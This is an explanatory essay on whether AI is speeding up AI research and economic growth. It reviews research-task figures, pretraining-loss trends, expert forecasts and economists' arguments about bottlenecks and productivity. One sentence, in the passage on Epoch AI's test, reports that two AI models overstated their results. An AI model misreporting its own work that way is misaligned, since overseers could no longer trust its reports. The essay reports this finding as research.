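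These proofs refute the idea that AI can only repeat what people already know. They do not show that technology as a whole is accelerating, because mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof at once, so a system can try millions of steps and keep those that work, and it needs no laboratory. AI research is an intermediate case, since it runs on computers but its experiments can be slow and expensive.

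### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

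Doubling in seven months is fast, but the effect on the speed of research is smaller than it may appear. Suppose that AI instantly does a share s of all research work and that people do the rest at their old pace. The most that research can speed up is

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

| Share of work done by AI | Greatest possible speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| 23% | 1.3 times |
| 46% | 1.9 times |
| 79% | 4.8 times |
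| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Even if the October figure applied to all of OpenAI's research, the company would be working less than twice as fast. Progress would become ten times as fast only when AI did nine tenths of the work, and automating the last few percent would add the most speed. The formula may understate the gain because it leaves out AI's ability to do some tasks far more often than people would, such as running thousands of extra experiments.

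The figures are also biased in an unknown direction. Researchers choose which tasks to give AI agents, so they may pick those that AI does well, or give it harder tasks as it improves. And a project that takes a year may need abilities that no two-hour task tests. Before these figures appeared, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, noted that experts disagreed considerably about what measurements of AI's research ability imply.

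#### Pretraining loss

The other new evidence concerns the results of AI research, whoever does it. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, a stage called pretraining. They score it by the probability pᵢ that it gave to each piece that actually came next. Over N pieces, the pretraining loss is

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

A lower loss means better predictions. If a model always gives the correct piece a probability of one quarter, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. If it gives one half, the loss is about 0.69. Researchers also use perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the loss. Perplexity is 4 in the first example and 2 in the second, as if the model were choosing among four or two equally likely pieces.

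Loss normally falls along a predictable curve, which researchers call a scaling law. In a simple form,

L = L₀ + a · C^(−α)

C is the computing power used in training, L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of computing can remove, and a and α are constants. If computing power grows by a constant percentage each year, the removable part of the loss shrinks by a constant percentage, so it falls by less each year. A removable loss of 0.8 that halves every two years falls by 0.4 in the first two years and by 0.2 in the next two.

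In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, measured on its own computer code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. METR analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. It calculated that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025, whereas scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

This is acceleration even in the strict sense. Because loss is the logarithm of perplexity, when loss falls seven times as fast, the percentage rate at which perplexity falls is also seven times as high. Few of the trends that futurists have cited since the 1990s meet that standard. But the faster period is less than a year long, and the data cover only one company's models and one kind of text. The record also does not show what caused the change, which could be better methods, better data or more computing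 power. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so it did not claim that this had already happened.

#### Evidence on the other side

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent one developed by people. Epoch gave the models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15 percent and 2 percent of its improvement, respectively, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method and still did not fully solve the task.

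*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reported a similar finding. Agents did all the engineering needed to study two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Together with OpenAI's figures, these tests suggest that AI has become good at carrying out research that someone else defined but is still much weaker at deciding what to try. This weakness matters because a feedback loop needs new methods, and a faster assistant may only help people find sooner the methods they would have found anyway.

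However, the tests are small, and their results are hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs, some of which needed new ideas. One possible reason is that an AI can use a proof checker to confirm exactly when it has succeeded, while training experiments give noisy results that are easy to misread. Theuneven results may also reflect a difference in effort, since Epoch's models had far fewer than 10,000 agents. Repeating the test with stronger models and a method still unknown to them would help decide between these explanations.

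Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic who had led some of the original work on scaling laws, questioned loss as a measure in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he argued that perplexity, which is calculated from loss, misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's leaders that companies agree on limits to AI's abilities and use perplexity as a yardstick. Such limits would give companies a reason to improve their models in ways perplexity does not capture, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work.

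Gaming is a more serious danger for a future limit than for OpenAI's past record, which was not subject to any limit. Kaplan's other criticism applies to both. Much recent progress in reasoning came after pretraining, so the slow fall in loss before 2026 understated how fast AI was improving, and the faster fall since then may overstate the change. METR's calculation is good evidence that one important part of AI development has sped up, but it does not mean AI is improving seven times as fast overall.

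### Patel changes his mind

Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast many AI researchers follow, had been a careful sceptic of short forecasts. In a June 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, he argued that language models do not learn on the job. A new employee improves over months by noticing mistakes and learning how the organisation works, while a model starts each session with much the same abilities. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn as easily as a human office worker by 2032. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, was at least most of a decade away.

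On 13 November 2026 he announced a new view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. OpenAI's figures on research tasks and METR's analysis of loss appeared later that month, so neither can have caused it.

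The forecast combines two steps, and the evidence for them differs. The first, from mathematics to AI research, is plausible because both are done largely on computers and produce results that a machine can score. OpenAI's task figures support this step, though Epoch's test suggests that it is not complete. The second, from AI research to every field by 2030, requires the AI systems doing the research to solve whatever still holds AI back elsewhere, including the problem of learning on the job that Patel described in 2025. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not show that they can do this, let alone how quickly. Others who follow the same news, such as Ege Erdil, expect it to take considerably longer.

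Patel's change of mind is more informative than a statement from someone who always expected an explosion, because he had given reasons for doubt and then named the evidence that changed his view. It is still one person's judgement, and as a podcaster who interviews people at the leading AI companies, he hears their expectations more often than most people do.

Some of those companies' leaders now give even earlier dates. According to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, on 25 November 2026 Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent. By "Minimal AGI" he means, roughly, AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. Legg has expected human-level AI in the late 2020s since at least 2011, so the recent results have made him more confident without moving his date much.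 Like Kurzweil, he chose his date when most AI researchers thought it absurdly early.

Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has moved his forecast further. In 2025 he spoke of AGI in five to ten years. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that he expected it within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". His standard for AGI is higher than Legg's, since he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Epoch ran a far easier version of this test, and the models that had not seen the answer failed it.

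## 2024 to 2026: why doubts about faster growth remain

Even if Hassabis is right that AGI is two or three years away, the economy could still grow at close to its usual rate. Many of today's dissenters expect something like this. They accept that AI is improving fast but doubt that it will speed up everything else as much. Rinehart (2024) summarizes most of this position in the title *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*.

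Some of these dissenters work at AI companies, including Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that AI will transform the economy when agents can coordinate with one another, an ability that tests of a single system's skill do not measure. Shane Legg, one of the co-authors, thinks "Minimal AGI" will probably arrive before 2028.

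### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) is a reply to forecasts from the AI industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February 2026 that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had suggested 30 percent or more. Ben Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Imas agree that AI's abilities are exploding. But they think growth above 10 percent in rich countries is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. That would be more than twice the long-run American rate, so even these dissenters allow for a large acceleration.

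Moll and Imas recommend deciding first how much richer people will be at some date, and only then working out the growth rate. If output grows by a factor M in n years, the yearly rate is

g = M^(1/n) − 1

An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7 percent a year.

| Growth a year | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
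| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 15% | 8.1 times | 66 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |

Amodei's range therefore means an economy four to eight times as large in 15 years. A slow start raises the growth rates needed later. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year for the first five years, it then has to grow by 6 percent a year to double by year 15, or by 25 percent a year to grow tenfold.

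The arithmetic shows how much growth a forecast implies, but a startling forecast can still be correct. Someone in 1700, used to growth of a fraction of a percent a year, would have found it hard to believe that income per person in the United States would grow by 2 percent a year for 150 years, to nearly 20 times its starting level.

#### Why the theory allows an explosion

Moll and Imas concede that standard growth theory permits double-digit growth. Normally, a country that adds machines without adding workers gets less from each extra machine. If machines can replace the workers, this limit disappears. In the simplest case, each dollar of capital produces a dollars of output a year, people invest a share s of output, and a share δ (delta) of the capital wears out each year. Then

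growth = s · a − δ

With a saving rate (s) of 25 percent and depreciation (δ) of 5 percent, growth is 2.5 percent if output per unit of capital (a) is 0.3 and 15 percent if it is 0.8. Saving matters as much as technology in this calculation. According to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026), the 11.7 and 2.2 percent rates in a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde differ because of how saving responds to automation.

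In Moll and Imas's view, double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, and not on things that still need human work or scarce materials.
3. Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

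If the five conditions were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of holding, the probability that all five hold would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. But they are not independent, since fast automation would give firms a reason to invest, and they may not all be necessary. In the formula above, growth reaches 15 percent with no further improvement in technology, because machines build more machines. Explosive research would be needed only to keep raising the growth rate.

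Some evidence goes against the assumption about research in the short run. Korinek and colleagues found that faster discovery adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because physical tasks still hold up research. They say this is probably a lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

Moll and Imas also suggest that AI insiders expect so much because they generalise from their own surroundings, have an interest in the outcome or find the mathematics seductive. Economists who have spent their careers studying 2 percent growth could be generalising too, so these explanations do little to settle who is right. The assumption about fast automation is easier to check. If machines took over several percent of all paid work each year, in construction and nursing as well as in software, Moll and Imas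 would lose their main reason for doubt.

#### The bet

In August 2026 Moll and Andrew Ho, but not Imas, bet $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, American real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year. A rebound from a recession would not count, because growth is measured from the peak, and the population figure includes only humans.

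At these odds, the bet breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. The odds only roughly show what the bettors believe, because money may matter less to them if the economy grows explosively. The bet is also about a stronger claim than Amodei's, since Moll would still win if growth reached 12 percent a year, which would be enough to make Amodei's forecast right.

### Weak links

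Several of the five assumptions rest on the idea of a bottleneck, a task that stays slow and so limits the gain from speeding up the others. If AI made 90 percent of an architect's ten-week project instant, but visiting the site and dealing with the planning office still took a week, the architect would work ten times as fast. The same limit applies to OpenAI's research, and a far better AI would add nothing more. Kevin Kelly described such a bottleneck in his complaint about "thinkism", with experiments as the slow task.

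Charles Jones, whose equation made growth depend on the number of researchers, applies the idea to the whole economy under the name "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. In a May 2026 talk, he estimated that unlimited free software would make Americans only 2 percent richer, because software is about 2 percent of GDP.

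How much a bottleneck costs depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily people can use more of one thing in place of another. Suppose that machines make some tasks free and unlimited, that these tasks account for a share s of spending, and that everyone else keeps doing the same work. If σ is below 1,

output after / output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the formula gives the same answer as the architect's project.

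| Share of tasks made free | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.005 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.19 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.8 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 3.2 times |
| 100% | unlimited | unlimited |

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports Jones's illustrative calculation that replacing all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent. This matches the column for an elasticity of substitution of 0.2. Korinek and colleagues, including Jones, use 0.5, which would double GDP. They note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and that at 1 or higher the potential gain in GDP has no ceiling.

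Knowing σ can settle the argument between Amodei and Moll. If 90 percent of tasks were automated within 15 years, on top of ordinary growth of 2 percent, the economy would grow by about 6 percent a year with σ at 0.2 and about 19 percent with σ at 0.5. Growth would be faster if displaced workers moved into the remaining tasks, and slower if machines' productivity were limited.

#### How fast weak links disappear

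Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Most progress therefore came from automating more tasks, and less came from improving machines at tasks they already did.

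Jones and Tonetti then simulated two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises only to 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite in about 2060. Growth accelerates in both cases, and the fast case matches Amodei's prediction within the period that Moll and Imas discuss. One input to the model is fragile, because Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks firms had automated in each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call heroic.

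Jones expects something between the two simulations. He thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year once nearly all the weak links are gone, which he expects to take decades. He has also suggested, more gloomily, that electricity, engines and computers may only have kept American growth from falling below 2 percent, and that AI may do the same for a while. Shortly after finishing the essay, Jones took leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic.

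Jones's software example is open to a strong objection. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) attributes half of American labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2024 to software and software research. That is about 1 percentage point a year, or 7 percent over the period, while the example limits the gain from infinite software to 2 percent. The example covers only the tasks that software already does, but programmers keep finding new tasks for it.

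*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) lists other things that Jones and Tonetti's model omits. New ideas in the model improve all tasks together, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. In the simulation in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can pass 20 percent when machines have automated only 30 percent of tasks. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* shows that, although the slowest task eventually sets the growth rate, decades of double-digit growth could come first.

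These replies weaken the argument about timing more than the argument about bottlenecks. Evidence from companies that have automated most of their work could help settle the bottleneck question. If such companies typically produced ten times as much with the same staff, rather than 80 percent more, weak links would matter far less than Jones thinks.

### Why slow sectors absorb spending

The American economist William Baumol described a related problem in the 1960s. A string quartet needs four players and about as much time as it did in Beethoven's day, yet musicians now earn far more, because otherwise they would take other jobs. Lemoine (2026) explains in *Why Are Plumbers Paid More in the US?* that, generally, as productivity raises wages in a fast-improving sector, employers in a slow sector have to match them, so the slow sector's prices rise relative to others.

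Growth then slows even though the fast sector keeps improving at the same rate. Suppose that half of all spending initially goes to a sector whose productivity grows by 20 percent a year, and half to a sector that never improves. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is one half, spending shifts steadily towards the slow sector. The economy's growth rate is roughly 20 percent multiplied by the fast sector's share of spending.

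| Year | Fast sector's share of spending | Growth of the whole economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 29% | 6% |
| 20 | 14% | 3% |
| 30 | 6% | 1% |

Aghion and colleagues used this idea to explain how nearly complete automation could coexist with steady growth. Whatever is essential but hard to improve limits the economy.

Radiology gives some support to this view. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, since machines would soon read scans better. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

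In *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle complains that studies of AI seldom ask what people will want from the extra productivity. If they mostly want care, housing and company, cheap text and code will satisfy little of that demand. Trammell goes further in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), arguing that it is impossible to tell from theory alone whether even full automation would raise GDP growth. Growth statistics weight each product by how much people spend on it, so if spending kept moving to new products that were still scarce, measured growth could stay ordinary while technological progress accelerated.

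However, Baumol's slow sectors are slow because people do the work, and this could change. Robots that built houses and looked after patients would move construction and care into the fast sector. Several years of rapid productivity growth in these activities, with prices there falling relative to wages, would remove this doubt, but a further jump in mathematics would not.

### The 2026 productivity figures

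American labour productivity grew by about 2.5 percent over the year to early 2026, while adjusted total factor productivity barely rose. A Kansas City Fed analysis found that a few industries account for most of the recent improvement. Fortune (2026) reports Bank of America's estimate that AI has so far added 0.1 percent, although the bank expects the eventual effect to be up to ten times as large.

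Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis used an AI model to search about 490,000 earnings calls by 5,198 American companies from 2000 to 2025 for remarks on productivity (Lichtenberg 2026, *Fed study*). By the end of 2025, about 15 percent of these remarks concerned AI, up from almost none before ChatGPT. But about 95 percent of the remarks about AI concerned gains that executives expected in the future, and this share had not fallen since 2023.

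Executives have an incentive to sound hopeful about AI on these calls, so their failure to report present gains is fairly convincing evidence that the gains had not yet arrived. The companies that spoke well of AI were also investing more, which suggests they meant it. However, the records end in 2025, before much of the progress described in the previous section. If gains are now arriving, the share of remarks about the future should fall in the calls for 2026 and 2027.

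The economist Serdar Ozkan suggested that AI may be producing gains that the statistics miss, because whatever AI makes abundant also becomes cheap. This is only partly right. Statisticians adjust output for falling prices, so a cheaper product need not mean less measured output. But the product's share of spending shrinks, as in Baumol's account, so later improvements in it add less to measured growth.

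Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, also thinks the gains have hardly spread beyond technology companies. As evidence, he points to profit margins, which rose from about 15 to 25 percent at the seven largest technology companies between early 2023 and early 2026 but stayed near 10 percent at the other companies in the S&P 500 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Top economist says AI just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype*). He blames regulation, data protection and the work of fitting AI into existing routines.

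Profit margins are a poor measure of productivity. If every supermarket used AI to cut its costs, competition would force them all to lower their prices, and margins would stay flat while productivity rose. The technology companies' margins partly reflect sales of chips and computing to everyone else. Slok's more useful warning is that firms that see no return may cut their spending on AI, which would slow AI's development.

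#### One formula, two forecasts

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage point a year to TFP growth over the next decade. The calculation multiplies two numbers:

gain in TFP = share of tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu put the share at 4.6 percent and the saving at 14.4 percent, which gives 0.66 percent over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs and got about 0.7 percentage points a year.

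Acemoglu's inputs already look too low. Agents now complete much longer tasks than 2023 systems could. Earlier research at the St. Louis Fed estimated that generative AI had raised productivity by 1.1 percent between 2022 and late 2024, more than Acemoglu allowed for a whole decade, though the two estimates use different measures of productivity. The St. Louis Fed estimate is also hard to reconcile with Bank of America's 0.1 percent, so nobody has a reliable figure for AI's contribution so far. Acemoglu now grants that current models have impressive abilities. According to *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he thinks companies may be producing "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence.

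### The productivity J-curve

Optimists have a good reply to these figures. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the boom followed about ten years later. In 2021 Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained such delays with the "productivity J-curve". A firm that adopts a new technology has to retrain its staff and redesign its work, and statisticians count little of this effort as output.

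If a firm whose 100 workers produce 100 units a year assigns ten of them to reorganising the business, output falls to 90 and measured productivity drops by 10 percent, although everyone is working as hard as before. If the same 100 workers produce 120 units two years later, measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, which overstates the improvement just as the earlier figure understated it. Plotted over time, measured productivity looks like the letter J.

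The J-curve predicts weak TFP alongside heavy investment in 2026, but a wasteful investment boom would look the same at this stage, so the theory can't be tested without a deadline. In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Stephen Messer (2026), who runs a company that sells AI, expects AI to take five to eight years to appear in the statistics, compared with about fifteen for computers. Counting from ChatGPT's release, that would mean 2027 to 2030. Others expect a longer wait. Aakash Kalyani of the St. Louis Fed says that technologies usually take 20 to 30 years to spread. The J-curve will be a weak explanation if TFP growth is still about 1 percent a year in the mid-2030s, but doubters will lose their best evidence if growth stays above 2 percent for several years before then.

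A late gain can also be temporary. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*. The light bulb raised productivity while it spread, and then its effect on growth faded. The dynamo and the microscope had longer-lasting effects, the dynamo because it led to further inventions in many industries and the microscope because it improved research. Expectations of lasting acceleration depend on AI resembling the microscope.

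#### The Gordon-Brynjolfsson bet

Brynjolfsson has bet Robert Gordon that output per hour in American businesses outside farming will grow by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the beginning of 2020 to the end of 2029. It grew by about 1.8 percent a year from late 2019 to early 2025. Growth of 2.5 percent over the following year raised the average to roughly 1.9 percent. Brynjolfsson is slightly ahead and would win if growth averaged about 1.6 percent a year for the rest of the decade.

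The lead is small enough for a recession or a revision of the data to reverse it. A win for Brynjolfsson would also be weak evidence of acceleration. By Gordon's figures, output per hour grew by 2.8 percent a year between 1920 and 1970, and Brynjolfsson could win with growth below that rate. And the bet concerns labour productivity, which heavy investment can raise even if the investment never pays off.

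### What Cowen and Thiel now say

The other well-known stagnationists have changed their views of AI more than their views of the economy. In April 2025 Tyler Cowen called OpenAI's o3 model AGI, well before most AI researchers would have used the term. But two months earlier he had estimated that AI would add only about half a percentage point to yearly growth. After 40 years, that would make the economy 22 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, a valuable gain but far from explosive growth.

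Cowen's main reason for doubting faster growth is that government, education and health care make up much of the economy and change slowly. As AI makes other things cheap, these sectors take a growing share of spending, much as Baumol described. If hospitals and schools reorganised around AI within a few years, that would be strong evidence against his estimate.

Peter Thiel told *The New York Times* in June 2025 that he still broadly believed technological progress had stagnated. He compared AI to the internet of the late 1990s, which he thought had added perhaps 1 percentage point a year to growth for 10 or 15 years, and he was unsure that a similar gain would end the stagnation. He also doubted that a lack of intelligence had held progress back, since society already had many clever people and had made little use of them. He gave dementia as an example of failure, saying he saw no progress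 on it in 40 or 50 years. An effective dementia treatment that AI helped find and regulators approved quickly would be good evidence against both parts of his argument.

Thiel's estimate of 1 percentage point and Cowen's of half a point are far below the 4 to 5 percent growth that Moll and Imas consider reasonable. People who doubt a growth explosion therefore disagree among themselves about whether AI will end the stagnation.

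### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this kind of dissent its best-known name in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". Many readers misunderstand the word "normal". In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics and expect changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

They divide technological change into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people begin to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. They argue that AI can speed up the early stages without speeding up the later ones. Factory owners gained little from electric motors at first, because they put them where the steam engine had been. The large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Self-driving cars have also been slow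 to spread. Robot cars completed a desert race organised by the American military in 2005, but more than 20 years later people still drive most journeys.

Unlike an electric motor, AI can help with its own adoption. An agent that can read a company's records and rewrite its software may do in weeks what used to take consultants years. This helps less where the delay comes from licensing boards, trade unions or patients' distrust. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption will be slow is therefore strongest in regulated and physical work and weakest in software, where adoption has been quick.

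Narayanan says the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern of the past, such as AI that improves itself. This exception is reasonable, but it makes the framework hard to refute, since a sudden acceleration would fall under it. Ordinary adoption is a fairer test. If hospitals, courts and building firms reorganised their work within two or three years of AI becoming able to do it, the comparison with electricity would fail even without self-improving AI.

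### Erdil's longer timeline

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has doubts about this exception. Unlike most of the dissenters, he thinks full automation would probably bring explosive growth, and he helped write Epoch AI's 2023 case for it. But he expects it later than many of his colleagues do.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, published on 27 November. They differ mainly over whether AI can greatly improve itself with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Erdil puts the chance of such a software-driven explosion within three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Kokotajlo also thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

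A 20 percent chance is high for something that would change the world so much, and both men thought the situation serious enough to need planning. Erdil argues that AI companies have been adding computing power and researchers' time while improving their software, so the record does not show how far software alone could go. An experiment could isolate the effect of software by giving AI agents a fixed amount of computing power. If the agents kept finding improvements, and each round came faster than the last, Erdil would have little reason left to expect a long wait.

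His forecasts for 2027 can be checked sooner. He expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam, a large online store, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Laundry folding has taken longer to automate than AI researchers expected, so success would remove one of the clearest examples of slow progress in physical work.

### Is the dispute philosophical?

As another explanation for why the two sides fail to persuade each other, *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that their disagreement is best understood as philosophical rather than technical. "Transformationalists" believe that AI will profoundly change society, while "skeptics" doubt that it can. Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, consider the change inevitable, and weak ones, such as Nick Bostrom, consider it likely. Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three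 questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead forecasts should look, and what path technology follows in the long run.

These categories fit the debate of 2005 better than that of 2026. Moll, Imas and Narayanan expect AI to change society greatly, which makes them transformationalists, but they reject the growth forecasts that usually go with that position. None of their reasons depends on intelligence being biological. Different time horizons explain part of the dispute, since Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, but people who choose different horizons may not disagree at all.

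Most of the other doubts concern measurable facts, such as how easily one task can replace another, how quickly firms reorganise and how much AI can improve with fixed computing power. Until these are measured, temperament may influence what people assume. But Patel changed his forecast after seeing what AI did in mathematics, which suggests his earlier view did not rest on a philosophy of history.

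Fisher and Severini are most persuasive on the long-run path of technology. Davidson's "standard" and "explosive" stories are based on different periods of history, and more data cannot show which to use, because machines could not do research on their own in either period.
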